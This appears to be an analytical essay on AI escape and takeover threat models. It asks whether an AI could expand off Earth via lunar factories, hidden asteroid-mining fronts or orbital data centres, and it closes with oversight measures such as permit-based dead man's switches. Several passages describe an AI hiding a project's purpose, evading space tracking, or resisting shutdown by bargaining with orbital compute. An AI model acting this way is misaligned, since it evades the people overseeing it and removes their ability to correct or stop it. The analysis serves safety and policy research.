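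So far engineers have demonstrated only pieces of such a system. NASA and its partners tested excavators and equipment for extracting oxygen from soil on a Hawaiian volcano in 2008 and 2010, and NASA's MOXIE experiment made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. The Japanese company Fanuc announced in 1980 that it would open a factory where robots made other robots, supervised by about 100 people. The only industrial system known to have full closure is the world economy, which includes billions of people. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and it still is.

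### From 100 tonnes to a million, and on to Mercury

If a base with closure c grows from a starting mass S to a final mass M, Earth has to supply (1 − c)(M − S) during that growth. For a 100-tonne seed that grows to a million tonnes at 99% closure, this is 0.01 × 999,900, or about 10,000 tonnes, a hundred times the mass of the seed. At 90% closure Earth would send about 100,000 tonnes, and at 99.9% about 1,000. Replacing worn-out imports would add to these amounts.

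Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one tonne on the Moon requires four tonnes in low Earth orbit. Delivering the 10,000 tonnes would therefore take 400 launches of a rocket that can lift 100 tonnes, and would put more than three times the mass of all today's active satellites into orbit. The base would have to double in mass a little over 13 times, and half of the deliveries would come during the last doubling. If governments stopped the flights just before that doubling, the base would stop growing at about half a million tonnes and have only its stocks for repairs.

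But 10,000 tonnes is tiny next to what Earth's factories make, so although a base would need goods from a great many industries, it would need only a little from each. The world produces about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, which weigh some 240,000 tonnes. Spread over 13 years, the deliveries to the Moon would weigh about 0.3% as much each year. The estimated cost is also small. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) estimates that building up a lunar industry, with a crewed outpost to support it, would cost less than 30% of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station. Those budgets are well under 0.1% of the countries' economies.

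Kokotajlo's calculation about Mercury starts with a colony of this size, 10⁹ kilograms, which doubles every month and reaches 10²³ kilograms after 47 doublings, or about four years. If each doubling instead took nine to fourteen months, as Binder finds for an automated economy on Earth, the same growth would take 35 to 55 years. Starting from NASA's 100 tonnes would add 13 doublings, which would take just over a year at Kokotajlo's rate and 10 to 16 years at Binder's.

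Growth on this scale is impossible without full closure, meaning that the base makes all its own parts. At 99% closure, imports from Earth would weigh 10²¹ kilograms, about 70% of the mass of the oceans. Even an AI that depended on Earth for only a millionth of its parts would need 10¹⁷ kilograms of deliveries. It therefore could not take Mercury apart until it could make its own chips, however quickly its industry doubled.

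### When machines could do the work alone

Most estimates of when AI could keep its own hardware running give no date, because they count from the point at which AI can do all the work. An exception is the timetable that Metzger and colleagues take from the roboticist Hans Moravec. It predicts robots that learn from trial and error, at about the level of a mouse, by 2030; robots that model the world around them, at the level of a monkey, by 2040; and robots that reason like people by 2050. Finishing the lunar programme requires only the mouse-level robots. The dates are more than twenty years old and come from projections of computing speed, so they are poor evidence today.

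*The industrial explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, expects robots to lag behind software. Robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, while AI algorithms take a year or less. Millions of copies of a new AI system can run immediately, but factories would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle for long. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also by Binder, says Unitree's child-sized humanoid robot costs about $13,500. It calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of human labor paid at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to reorganize for the fastest growth.

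Others expect this to go much faster. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks a large population of superhuman AIs could have molecular nanotechnology within a year or two, which might shrink the seed to about the 30 grams that Armstrong and Sandberg imagine. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult such technologies are to build. It identifies only one public example, Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks. Nobody has done the same for a chip plant on the Moon, so for now a forecast of a small seed within a few years rests mostly on assumptions about how clever the AI will be.

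### A large seed or a small one

If the seed has to be large, or has to import a few per cent of its parts for a decade, the premise about industry holds. The AI would then need hundreds of launches and a steady supply from chip plants in several countries, any of which could interrupt that supply. This is clearly the case with present technology, though the AI could still buy from those industries without controlling them.

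The premise would be false as it stands if a base could grow from a small seed of machines. If 50 tonnes of machines could make everything they needed from rock and sunlight, an AI would need one or two heavy rockets and no industrial base after that. But such machines would work even better on Earth, where geology has already concentrated the ores, whereas a lunar factory has to process 45 tonnes of soil for every tonne of its own mass. Earth also has air, water and workshops, and a missing part can arrive the next morning. So an AI with a small seed could multiply its machines on Earth first, and would be rich and powerful there before it left.

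It could do this, but might not want to. An AI that wanted as much industry as possible should start on Earth at once, as Kokotajlo argued, and Binder agrees in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* that competition makes restraint unstable. But an AI that mainly wanted to avoid being switched off would do better to send a small seed into space at once, if one was enough to escape. Suppose that people have a 20% chance each year of discovering its plans and stopping it. If its machines double every year, after five years on Earth it has 32 times as many, but only a 33% chance of still being free to use them. The extra machines would help it little, since one seed is enough. It could also keep growing on Earth after sending the seed, because losing 50 tonnes of machines would hardly slow it down.

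An AI could also expand its industry on Earth without taking over. If it controlled 0.01% of the world's output, it would need about 13 doublings to match everyone else, even if everyone else's output stayed constant. A 100-tonne seed would need the same number to reach a million tonnes, and a base may become self-sufficient well before that. If industry grew equally fast in both places, an AI that started both projects in the same year could be safe in space while it was still a minor producer on Earth. A takeover would be more likely to come first if industry grew faster on Earth than in space, or if a self-sufficient base had to be larger.

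People also might not let an AI grow on Earth. A factory that doubled every year would soon need its neighbours' land, water and electricity, and each new site would require somebody's consent. The same factory on the Moon would displace nobody, so a government that refused to allow it in a populated area might willingly pay to have it built there.

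## What it takes for expansion to go unopposed

The second premise, that an AI needs the power to prevent or defeat opposition, depends on why nobody stops the AI from expanding. People might permit the expansion, fail to notice it or decide not to act, even though they could have stopped it. The lack of opposition would suggest that the AI is stronger than they are only if they were unable to act.

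### Four reasons why nobody steps in

Governments permit some activities in space, such as asteroid mining. Since 2015 American law has let companies keep what they mine there, and several start-ups have raised money to try it. Governments may also permit orbital data centres. *Orbital data centres risk military attacks as AI drives computing demand* (Doyle and Pashankar, 2026) reports that the rocket company Blue Origin has applied to operate more than 50,000 of them. An AI that ran such a company's machines would share the company's permission until the licence ended.

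An artificial object in space can go unrecognised even when its launch was world news. In January 2025 astronomers announced a new asteroid that passed closer to Earth than the Moon does. They deleted the entry less than 17 hours later, because the object was the Tesla that SpaceX had launched into orbit around the Sun in 2018. The checks that should have identified the car had all failed. Astronomy's *Astronomers just deleted an asteroid* (2025) lists several earlier mistakes of this kind, including a European comet probe that briefly had an asteroid number.

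Opponents who are able to attack may choose not to, as Russia has in the war in Ukraine. Russia has called European satellites that help Ukraine's military "legitimate targets". In May 2026 it moved four military satellites close to a Western radar satellite that supplies Ukraine with images, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). Russia has missiles that can destroy satellites in low orbit, but it has not fired one at these satellites. No state has ever used a ground-launched missile against another state's satellite, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. Such an attack would be a clear use of force under international law and would invite retaliation.

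The best example of opponents who cannot act is older. From 1956, American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union at about 21 kilometres. Soviet radar tracked them and Moscow protested, but Soviet fighters and missiles could not reach them until May 1960, when a newer missile brought one down. For four years the United States was stronger in this one respect, yet it controlled no Soviet territory. So even when opponents are unable to stop an AI's expansion, that implies less than the counterargument needs. An AI has gone a long way towards a takeover if soldiers cannot retake a launch site in their own country, but if they cannot hit a machine near Jupiter, the reason may only be that it is far away.

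A defender of the premise can answer that the other three reasons are fragile. Governments can withdraw a licence, discover a secret or change their minds, and the AI would need them to do none of these until its base could do without deliveries. This is a good argument that such an escape is unlikely. But an AI that was lucky for ten years would still have escaped without a takeover, because it would have left without ever being stronger than the people who let it go.

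### Bostrom's threshold

The "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seems directly relevant here. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, defines a set of capabilities as above the threshold if a wise singleton that had them could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and careful about risks to its own survival. A "singleton" is an agent with no internal conflicts and no opponents.

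The threshold appears to be low, since human intelligence is already enough that a united and patient humanity could eventually settle much of the universe. Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy available to such a civilization could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ human lives.

Being above the threshold does not show how much an agent controls now. Humanity is above it but has little in space beyond some satellites and a few probes. The definition assumes that nobody opposes the expansion, so meeting it does not show that an AI would be unopposed. An AI that could fill the Solar System with machines if everyone left it alone might still lose its only data centre to a court order.

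The "superpowers" Bostrom describes, such as hacking, strategy and technology research, are closer to what the premise requires because they are defined relative to the AI's opponents. An AI has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

In Bostrom's sketch of a takeover, the AI is also unopposed in more than one sense. It first prepares in secret and pretends to be friendly, so people do not know to resist. Later it acts openly, and may begin by killing people to remove opposition. That order of events fits the counterargument, since the opposition is gone before the AI spreads through the universe. But the sketch leaves open what the AI could build off Earth during the secret phase.

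### What governments can already do

A government would have to detect an AI's expansion before it could stop it, and launches are hard to miss. Military Times' *Space warfare in 2026* (2026) reports that American missile-warning satellites detect launches anywhere in the world, often within seconds of ignition. These satellites look for ballistic missiles, and a heavy space rocket burns longer and brighter than most of those, but they cannot detect what the rocket is carrying.

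Radars and telescopes track satellites once they are in orbit. The United States, Britain and Australia are building a network of three radar sites to track objects in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. *Space Force Deploys DARC Early for Space Domain Awareness* (Edwards, 2026) reports that American forces are already using the network, ahead of full acceptance. American satellites also manoeuvre close to objects at that height to inspect them, and China has at least ten satellites that watch other spacecraft.

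Jamming is the most common way to interfere with a satellite. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* covers 13 countries that are developing ways to attack space systems, including missiles fired from the ground, weapons already in orbit, lasers and similar beams, electronic jamming and cyberattacks. In actual wars, countries have used only non-destructive methods. American officials say that jamming, dazzling or hacking happens every day or nearly every day.

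Four states have destroyed satellites in tests: the United States, Russia, China and India. The height of the target largely determines how long the debris lasts. China hit one of its own weather satellites at 865 kilometres in 2007 and made 3,536 trackable pieces, which the Secure World Foundation expects to stay in orbit for decades (*Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing*, 2024). The United States hit a failed spy satellite at about 247 kilometres in 2008 and made about 175 pieces. Russia's test in November 2021 made more than 1,500 and endangered the crews of two space stations. The four countries' tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces, of which 2,773 were still in orbit in early 2026.

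More countries could probably shoot down satellites if they had to, because any country with advanced missile defences has most of what it needs. A missile that can carry an interceptor 2,000 kilometres across the ground can lift it to an altitude of roughly 1,000 kilometres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A satellite is also an easier target than a warhead, because it follows a predictable path and normally releases no decoys.

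Weapons in orbit add another option. In September 2026 the United States confirmed for the first time that it has some, though officials would not describe them (Associated Press, *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*, 2026). The Space Force says its aim is deterrence (Dinner, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*, 2026). Russia is also developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could threaten every satellite in low orbit at once.

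So in low orbit, governments lack a reason to act more than they lack the means. Debris from an attack would damage their own satellites, and the Lowy Institute warns that an attack on an orbital data centre could endanger unrelated spacecraft for years. Doyle and Pashankar add that the major space powers have the most to lose from debris, so a country with few satellites might be more willing to attack. Governments would presumably accept a lot of debris if they believed an AI threatened their survival, but they would first have to be convinced of the threat. They would probably also try to have the owner switch off an orbital data centre before attacking it.

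An AI also depends on the restraint of more governments after launch. It needs only one government's consent to launch a rocket, but it then needs at least four not to attack its satellite in low orbit. However, the country that licensed the satellite would treat a strike on it as an attack on itself, so the AI could have the protection of a large military without commanding any forces of its own.

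### How this weakens with distance

As an AI expands away from Earth, missiles are the first weapons that can no longer reach it. Nearly all existing interceptors are too weak to hit anything in geostationary orbit. China may be an exception. It launched an object to 30,000 kilometres in 2013, which the U.S. Space Force takes as a sign of a basic capability against higher orbits, but the Federation of American Scientists finds no evidence that any such weapon is operational.

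Sensors also become less effective with distance, and better engineering can only partly offset this. The Moon is nearly eleven times as far away as geostationary orbit, so the same satellite there looks about 115 times fainter through a telescope. Its radar echo is about 13,000 times weaker, because the signal spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. The volume to search is also larger. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force eyes up to five cislunar satellites by 2029* (2026) puts the region between Earth and Moon at 1,728 times the volume of geosynchronous orbit, which is the ratio for a sphere twelve times as wide.

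*Quadratic shift-and-stack for Ground-Based Optical Detection of Faint Cislunar Objects* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes why faint objects near the Moon are hard to detect from the ground. Moonlight hides them, and a long exposure smears them into a streak. Astronomers usually take many short exposures, shift each to follow the object and add them up, but that works only if they can predict how the object moves. Near the Moon, the gravity of the Earth and Moon bends the object's apparent path within five or ten minutes. Li and colleagues correct for the bend. In observations of the Chinese satellite Tiandu-1, the older method stopped improving after 29 minutes of images, while theirs was still improving at 46. In simulations, their method could detect objects up to two and a half times fainter. That gain is small next to a factor of 115, and searching for an object whose motion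 is unknown takes far more computing.

Safety around the Moon currently depends largely on operators' honesty. *Protecting cislunar space* (Hedrick, Dailey and Bender, 2025) explains that nobody keeps an independent catalogue of objects at the Moon or Mars like the one the American military keeps for Earth orbit. Operators report their spacecraft's positions to a small NASA team, which works mainly by email. China reports its spacecraft at Mars but not those orbiting the Moon. An AI could hide a lunar satellite from this system by not reporting it.

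The gap will probably narrow. About ten active satellites operate in the region, according to Breaking Defense's *With eyes on future NASA moon base* (2026), and the Space Force plans one called Oracle that would look for objects without being told where to point. It is also considering up to five more, ready for launch by late 2029 and operating by 2031. These might watch the region as well as help with navigation and communications. American commanders now openly treat the region as a place where they may have to fight. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force to Issue Cislunar RFIs for Commercial Tech, AI* quotes the US secretary of war as predicting that whoever controls the region and the deep sea will "control the next fight".

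For the first years after an escape, an AI beyond the Moon would be protected more by being hidden than by being out of reach. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately struck an asteroid 160 metres wide, 11 million kilometres from Earth, after a ten-month flight. People could do the same to a base on an asteroid if they knew which asteroid it was on, and if the base could not shoot back or dig in. A large base on the Moon would be easier to find, because spacecraft in lunar orbit already photograph the surface in enough detail to show individual landers.

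### A superintelligence with only satellites

A useful test of how much power an AI could have in space while governments can still strike back is a scenario where a superintelligence has hacked up to several thousand satellites but owns nothing on the ground. The scenario assumes that the AI can persuade and manipulate people with superhuman skill, and that it may be acting for itself or for a small group. But military satellites are too well protected for it to take, and online it can do only simple things, roughly what one competent person could finish in ten minutes.

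The scenario uses a scale of power that runs from disruption through coercion to control. Disruption is temporary chaos or loss of services. Coercion is sustained leverage that makes people do particular things, and control is a lasting ability to dictate policy or run particular infrastructure.

A superintelligence could easily disrupt satellite navigation. Interference already affects more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly as a side effect of wars, and a superintelligence could direct it at chosen targets. Phone networks would also suffer because their masts get the time from GPS. A 2019 study for a US government agency estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, compared with about $9.6 billion a day for the COVID-19 pandemic. The GPS figure could be low, since a British estimate puts the cost of losing satellite navigation at £7.64 billion over seven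 days, or about £1.1 billion a day, in an economy roughly an eighth the size. But even a loss of several billion dollars a day would cause a recession without giving the AI control of the country.

The AI could coerce people by offering to stop the disruption, or by using what it saw from orbit. With 500 observation satellites it could photograph most places several times a day, though not in enough detail to recognise a face. Control would be much harder than coercion. It might be possible for a while in places such as some Pacific islands, where most television comes by satellite and there are few cables, but large rich countries have too many other ways to communicate.

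In its strongest form, the attack has three phases. The AI secretly gathers information and money, then covertly influences elections and conflicts, and finally disrupts many services at once. The author thinks the AI would do better to stay in the second phase, because open attacks would show people which satellites it held. They could then trace the intrusion to the ground stations and shut those down. Operators recovered from the Viasat attack within days, and atomic clocks would keep networks on time during a recovery, some for about three days and the best for about eight months. If all that failed, governments could shoot the satellites down.

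The AI loses because it cannot replace what governments destroy, while they can repair their own systems or switch to others. This is good evidence for the counterargument in the case of today's satellites.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for a self-sufficient base that can grow. Suppose an AI has N machines, which increase by a fraction g each year through building and repair, and its opponents destroy k of them a year. The number of machines then changes by gN − k a year. Hacked satellites wear out and nothing replaces them, so g is negative and the fleet shrinks even if k is zero. If a base grows by 50% a year and its opponents destroy 100 machines a year, it breaks even at 200 machines. A smaller base shrinks, but one with 300 machines gains 150 and loses 100 in the first year, and it gets further ahead every year unless its opponents can destroy more. These numbers are invented,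 and a war with an established base would involve much more. But they show that the AI's defeat in the scenario depends on the assumption that it cannot build anything, so it does not generalize to all fighting from space.

### Hiding what a project is for

If a base is vulnerable only while it is small, an AI might need to go unnoticed for just a few years. Stone, whose three-stage model includes a race to build a Dyson swarm, thinks the first builder could pose as an asteroid-mining company. A mining project needs solar collectors anyway, so even people who saw them might accept the explanation. The collectors would also be very thin and hard to see edge-on, and the Sun's glare hides anything on the far side of the Solar System. Stone is only about 20% sure that somebody could do this, and thinks the deception would not last long.

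A short time might be enough to get far ahead of a competitor. In Stone's calculation, the first builder's collector area grows to about 80 times its original size after four years and 150 times after five. If the builder began with $500 million, a rival who noticed after four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. But a government that discovered an AI's escape project in its fourth year would not need to catch up if it could still cut off the supplies.

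A commenter on Stone's essay objected that such a project could not be discreet, because most of the technology doesn't exist. The commenter said today's research is as far from a self-copying factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. Closing that gap quickly would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which employed some 400,000 people at its peak.

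This is a strong objection to a secret project that has to invent everything itself. It is weaker if a capable AI can do much of the research in software, although somebody would still have to build and test the machines, and tests in space begin with a launch that everyone can see. It is weaker still if other people do the research openly. Governments want a lunar industry, and companies want to mine asteroids. If they develop machines that can build most of their own parts, an AI that operates those machines would only have to hide what it meant to do with them.

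Commercial secrecy would give an AI an excuse to hide where its spacecraft were going. The asteroid-mining company AstroForge at first planned not to reveal which asteroid its probe would visit, to keep competitors from getting there first. It named the target in January 2025, partly because astronomers had objected. No rule required it to, because spacecraft in deep space don't need a public flight plan, according to Astronomy. The American Astronomical Society has asked American operators to publish and update the paths of everything they send there. That would make a hidden base harder to supply, but a mining company could publish every path truthfully without revealing what its machines were building on arrival.

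## Off-world infrastructure that people build and hand to AI

An AI would have little to hide if people put its hardware into space. Companies would pay for the satellites, governments would license them, and rockets would openly carry them up with AI systems on board to do paid work. If one of those systems stopped obeying some years later, it would not have needed its own rockets, mines or chip plants, because its owners had them.

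Filling an orbit with computers still takes a broad industrial base, so the premise about industry holds in this case. But that base belonged to people throughout, so the AI's having infrastructure in space does not imply that it controls Earth's industry. A defender of the counterargument can still say that such an AI has not escaped, because its hardware needs Earth. Whether that is right depends on what companies launch and how they maintain it.

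### What companies plan to launch

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, gave SpaceX permission for up to a million satellites carrying AI chips, a project called Starmind. SpaceX described the project as a first step towards a civilization that "can harness the Sun's full power", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse, partly because of the risk of collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The first satellite must be working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If SpaceX misses a deadline, it loses the permission, according to IBTimes UK's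 *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). SpaceX had asked to be exempt from such deadlines.

The FCC has accepted SpaceX's plan for limiting debris only for altitudes below 600 kilometres, and the company must apply again before it goes higher. The sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) has 998,240 satellites, all between 686 and 1,002 kilometres up. Unless SpaceX has changed the layout, it still needs approval for every satellite in it.

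Other companies have followed. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) lists plans by the start-up Starcloud for 88,000 orbital data centres and by Blue Origin for 51,000 (51,600 in the company's filing). A company called Orbital wants 100,000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation*. Mathur's *Data centres in space?* reports that the FCC was still reviewing the other proposals in late November.

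Google is moving more slowly. The test satellite it launched in October has solar panels rated at about one kilowatt, and Semana's *La apuesta de Google por llevar la inteligencia artificial al espacio* (2026) says two more prototypes should follow in early 2027. The eventual design is a cluster of 81 satellites within a one-kilometre radius, linked by lasers. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* reports that Google thinks such clusters could become feasible around 2035 and does not call the project a data centre.

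When SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, it described longer-term plans for factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar material and launch them into deep space electromagnetically. Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026) notes that SpaceX has been more careful with investors, warning them that its orbital computing plans are unproven and might never be commercially viable.

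### What it would cost, and who would do the repairs

Forethought estimates that sending a kilogram to low orbit costs about $1,500 today. Several studies give a price at which orbital data centres would start to make sense, but their figures differ because they count different costs. Google's design paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), compares the cost of power. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) adds the cost of building the spacecraft.

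| Price per kilogram | What it would achieve |
|---|---|
| $250, launch only | Solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid power on Earth (Forethought) |
| $200, launch only | A year of power costs about the same in orbit as on Earth (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*) |
| $100, launch only | A whole data centre costs about the same in orbit as on Earth (Forethought) |
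| $250–1,000, launch and construction | Orbit matches Earth before ground links, operations and failures (Turyshev) |

In Forethought's model, everything except the chips costs about $12 billion over five years for a one-gigawatt data centre on the grid, or $12,000 per kilowatt. Turyshev assumes about 40 kilograms of spacecraft per kilowatt, so an orbital data centre would match the cost on Earth if construction and launch together cost $300 per kilogram. If launch cost $100 of that, $200 would be left to build each kilogram of satellite, which would be difficult but physically possible.

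Estimates differ most on weight. Musk has said that a tonne of satellite could run 100 kilowatts of computing, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, or 50 to 75 if the design includes robots, spare parts and a reserve. Using Musk's figure and a launch price of $200 a kilogram, van Berkel (2026) calculates in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* that launching one gigawatt of computing would cost $2 billion. At the same price, launching Turyshev's heavier design would cost $10–15 billion.

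They also disagree about the cost of maintenance. Musk expects "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". Forethought agrees that nobody will repair the satellites, but counts the lack of repairs as an expense. When chips fail, their solar panels and radiators sit idle, so over five years an operator would need to launch about 38% more non-chip hardware.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) describes a design for a system that robots can repair. A one-megawatt cluster would have ten active spacecraft and a spare, with 200 removable computing cartridges. Each year, robots would perform about 400 operations, and rockets would bring 5.3 to 9.0 tonnes of supplies. At one gigawatt, the middle estimate is 6,600 tonnes of supplies a year, more than half the weight of all the active satellites now in orbit. No robot in space has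 yet worked at close to this rate. Dextre, the best-known repair robot in space, replaces batteries and cameras on the International Space Station while people steer it from the ground.

For an AI that has stopped obeying, whether it could repair the hardware matters more than the price. If it took over satellites of the kind Forethought expects, it could not repair them. Turyshev's cluster would come with robots, tools and a store of parts meant to last about six months. Only about 70 of its 400 yearly replacements would be for broken parts. The rest would be scheduled, mostly to keep the hardware up to date, and an AI that cared only about staying on could skip them. If the store held six months' worth of parts for both kinds of replacement, it might then last nearly three years, though lacking one type of pump could shut the cluster down much sooner.

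The studies agree more closely on what the satellites would do. They are well suited to running a finished AI model, because a single satellite can answer a request by itself, but poorly suited to training a new one, which requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Van Berkel compares 8,000 satellites joined by lasers with 8,000 racks of chips in a building, and finds that the satellites could pass roughly a thousandth as much data from one half of the network to the other. Van Berkel roughly estimates that training on the satellites would cost at least a hundred times more, and even ten years looks optimistic for fixing this. Google hopes for laser links a hundred times faster, which would close much of the gap.

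With free sunlight, an AI might not be concerned about energy use, but the delay would be a problem. A training run that takes three months on the ground would take 25 years if it ran a hundred times slower, and few of the satellites would last that long. So an AI cut off in orbit in the 2030s could probably keep thinking and perhaps adjust itself in small ways, but would struggle to build a much more capable successor there.

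### What the satellites would still need from Earth

An AI that runs on a satellite does not necessarily control it. Turyshev recommends keeping customers' software completely separate from the thrusters, power switches, robots and main encryption keys. An operator that followed this advice would keep command of the satellite whatever the AI on board did.

The separation may be hard to maintain as fleets grow. Starlink satellites each make around 35 to 40 manoeuvres a year to avoid collisions, according to Forethought. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one manoeuvre every second, so software would have to decide on nearly all of them. Ordinary software can do this, as Starlink's does now, but an operator with a very capable AI on the same satellites might well give it the job, along with fault-finding and repairs, to save money.

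Even if the AI controlled everything on board, it would still depend on Earth, first for chips, which no factory in space can make, and then for rocket launches on an unprecedented scale. A million satellites that each last five years require 200,000 replacements a year. At 40 per rocket, that is 5,000 launches a year, or about 14 a day. Current site approvals allow SpaceX's Starship rocket 145 launches a year. Governments could stop the replacements by closing the launch pads.

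Ground links are different because people need them as much as the AI does. Starmind would send most of its traffic by laser through Starlink satellites to ground stations, with radio as a backup for commands. Turyshev estimates that one satellite with a laser link to the ground could average about 7 gigabits a second through a single station, or 13 with four stations to get around clouds. That is a tight limit for a data centre, but it would still let an AI send a great many emails and payments. Without any link, the AI would lose its income and its influence on Earth, but its chips would keep running and the operator would have no way to send a shutdown command.

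A dead satellite can stay in orbit for a century or more at 800 kilometres, while below 600 kilometres the thin air brings it down within several years. But radiation is harder on chips in the higher orbits, and Forethought expects them to start degrading within a year or two at 800 to 1,000 kilometres, even behind shielding. The first problems would probably be memory errors, since a Google chip survived a dose that would take at least seven years to build up at 800 kilometres.

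Collisions could be a bigger problem. About half of the satellites in SpaceX's sample layout fly in single rings of more than 11,000, or one every four kilometres. When some failed, the rest would have to avoid them using their remaining propellant.

Such a fleet might fail slowly. In a hypothetical fleet of a million satellites, if 15% of those still working failed each year and nobody replaced them, 44% would still work after five years and 20% after ten. It would take about 25 years for the number to fall to the roughly 17,000 active today. This probably overstates how long the AI's fleet would last, because failures would become more common as thrusters and solar panels wore out around the same time. Chips inside the surviving satellites would also fail. At the 9% a year that Forethought assumes, only 28% of the fleet's original computing power would be left after five years and 8% after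 ten.

But the remaining 8% could still be a lot of computing power if the fleet is very large. If each of the million satellites gave its chips 100 kilowatts, the fleet would begin with 100 gigawatts. That could match more than 200 million human brains at first and about 17 million after ten years, according to the very rough estimate of the brain's computing power that Binder uses. The fleet would eventually run down, but that is little reassurance if the AI can do its damage in the first month.

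An AI in this position would not have escaped, but it could have real power for years without having taken over anything on Earth. It would also have something to bargain with. If much of the world's computing were in orbit, a government that closed the launch pads would cut off computing for its own hospitals, banks and weapons designers. Everyone wanted the hacked satellites gone in the scenario of a superintelligence with only satellites, but here customers would want the service back, and the AI might get its replacement chips by agreeing to restore it.

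### What factories on the Moon would change

If factories beyond Earth could build satellites, an embargo on launches from Earth would no longer eventually eliminate the fleet. With B new satellites a year and 15% failing each year, the fleet settles at B ÷ 0.15. A factory that made 3,000 a year could therefore support 20,000 satellites indefinitely, more than are active now.

That assumes the factory also makes the chips, which SpaceX's lunar factories almost certainly would not do at first. In Turyshev's figures, the computing cartridges weigh about 5 tonnes per megawatt, roughly a tenth of the whole system. It would make sense to build the panels, radiators and frames on the Moon and ship the cartridges from Earth. This would cut the weight of deliveries by about 90%, but the AI would depend just as much on Earth for the cartridges.

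It would change how the embargo worked, though. Chips are light and valuable, so a company running a lunar factory would want a large stock on site so that a late rocket didn't stop production. The factory would also come with robots, power, excavators and years of experience in making repairs without help. People would already have delivered, for commercial reasons, most of the seed that an AI would otherwise have to smuggle off Earth. The AI would still have to learn to make chips and to repair the factory itself before the stock ran out.

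The counterargument is weakest if people build off-world infrastructure and hand it to AI. Orbital data centres give an AI a foothold in space that lasts for years. If people built a lunar industry that could make nearly all its own parts, an AI could use it to escape without ever controlling a factory on Earth. But no such industry exists, and the engineering studies put chip-making near the end of its development, so governments would have a long time to notice what they were building.

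### Legal authority without practical reach

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that governments would keep their legal authority over chips in orbit but lose most of their ability to enforce it. Leicht assumes that launch costs keep falling and that much of the computing capacity built in the 2030s goes into space. American courts could still give orders to the American firms that own the chips. But if a firm ignored those orders, or the AI on the chips stopped responding, the government could not send in the National Guard or have a power company turn off the substation. It could try to shoot down American companies' satellites, or hope that the firm would still obey a court order.

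The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". A state that registers a satellite also keeps jurisdiction over it. However, the treaty doesn't define supervision or require a state to be able to switch anything off.

American regulators so far mostly supervise satellite traffic. SpaceX must report every six months how often its satellites came close to other objects or changed course, and how many stopped working, according to Qazinform's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites* (2026). The FCC's role grew out of licensing radio, and Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* describes open questions about its authority over other activities in space. Congress has spent nearly a decade on a broader law without passing one. It is therefore unclear which agency,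 if any, is responsible for supervising what an AI on a satellite does.

Leicht says that members of Congress are introducing an AI Kill Switch Act to ensure that the government can stop a dangerous AI deployment on its own authority. Leicht argues that a law passed after the satellites are up would achieve little, because the government could have the legal right to stop an AI but lack the means to do it.

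Leicht probably understates how much control would remain. Leicht expects control to shift to the launch sites and the agencies that license them, and those agencies would have considerable leverage over a fleet that needs launches to replace the 15% of its satellites it loses each year. But a launch embargo takes years to have much effect, whereas a utility can cut power to a building in seconds.

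### A switch that works when contact is lost

Leicht proposes refusing permission for such satellites unless governments can monitor them and shut them down remotely. For those who want to be "maximally paranoid", Leicht also suggests a dead man's switch that turns the chips off if they lose contact with the ground.

Each satellite could have a small controller, separate from the AI's chips, that supplies them with power only while it holds a valid permit. A centre on the ground would sign a new permit every few days with a secret key. The controller could check signatures but not produce them, so even an AI that read everything on the satellite couldn't forge a permit. If permits stopped arriving for any reason, the chips would lose power. Closing the ground stations would therefore shut down a disobedient AI, whereas without the controller it would keep running with nobody able to command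 it.

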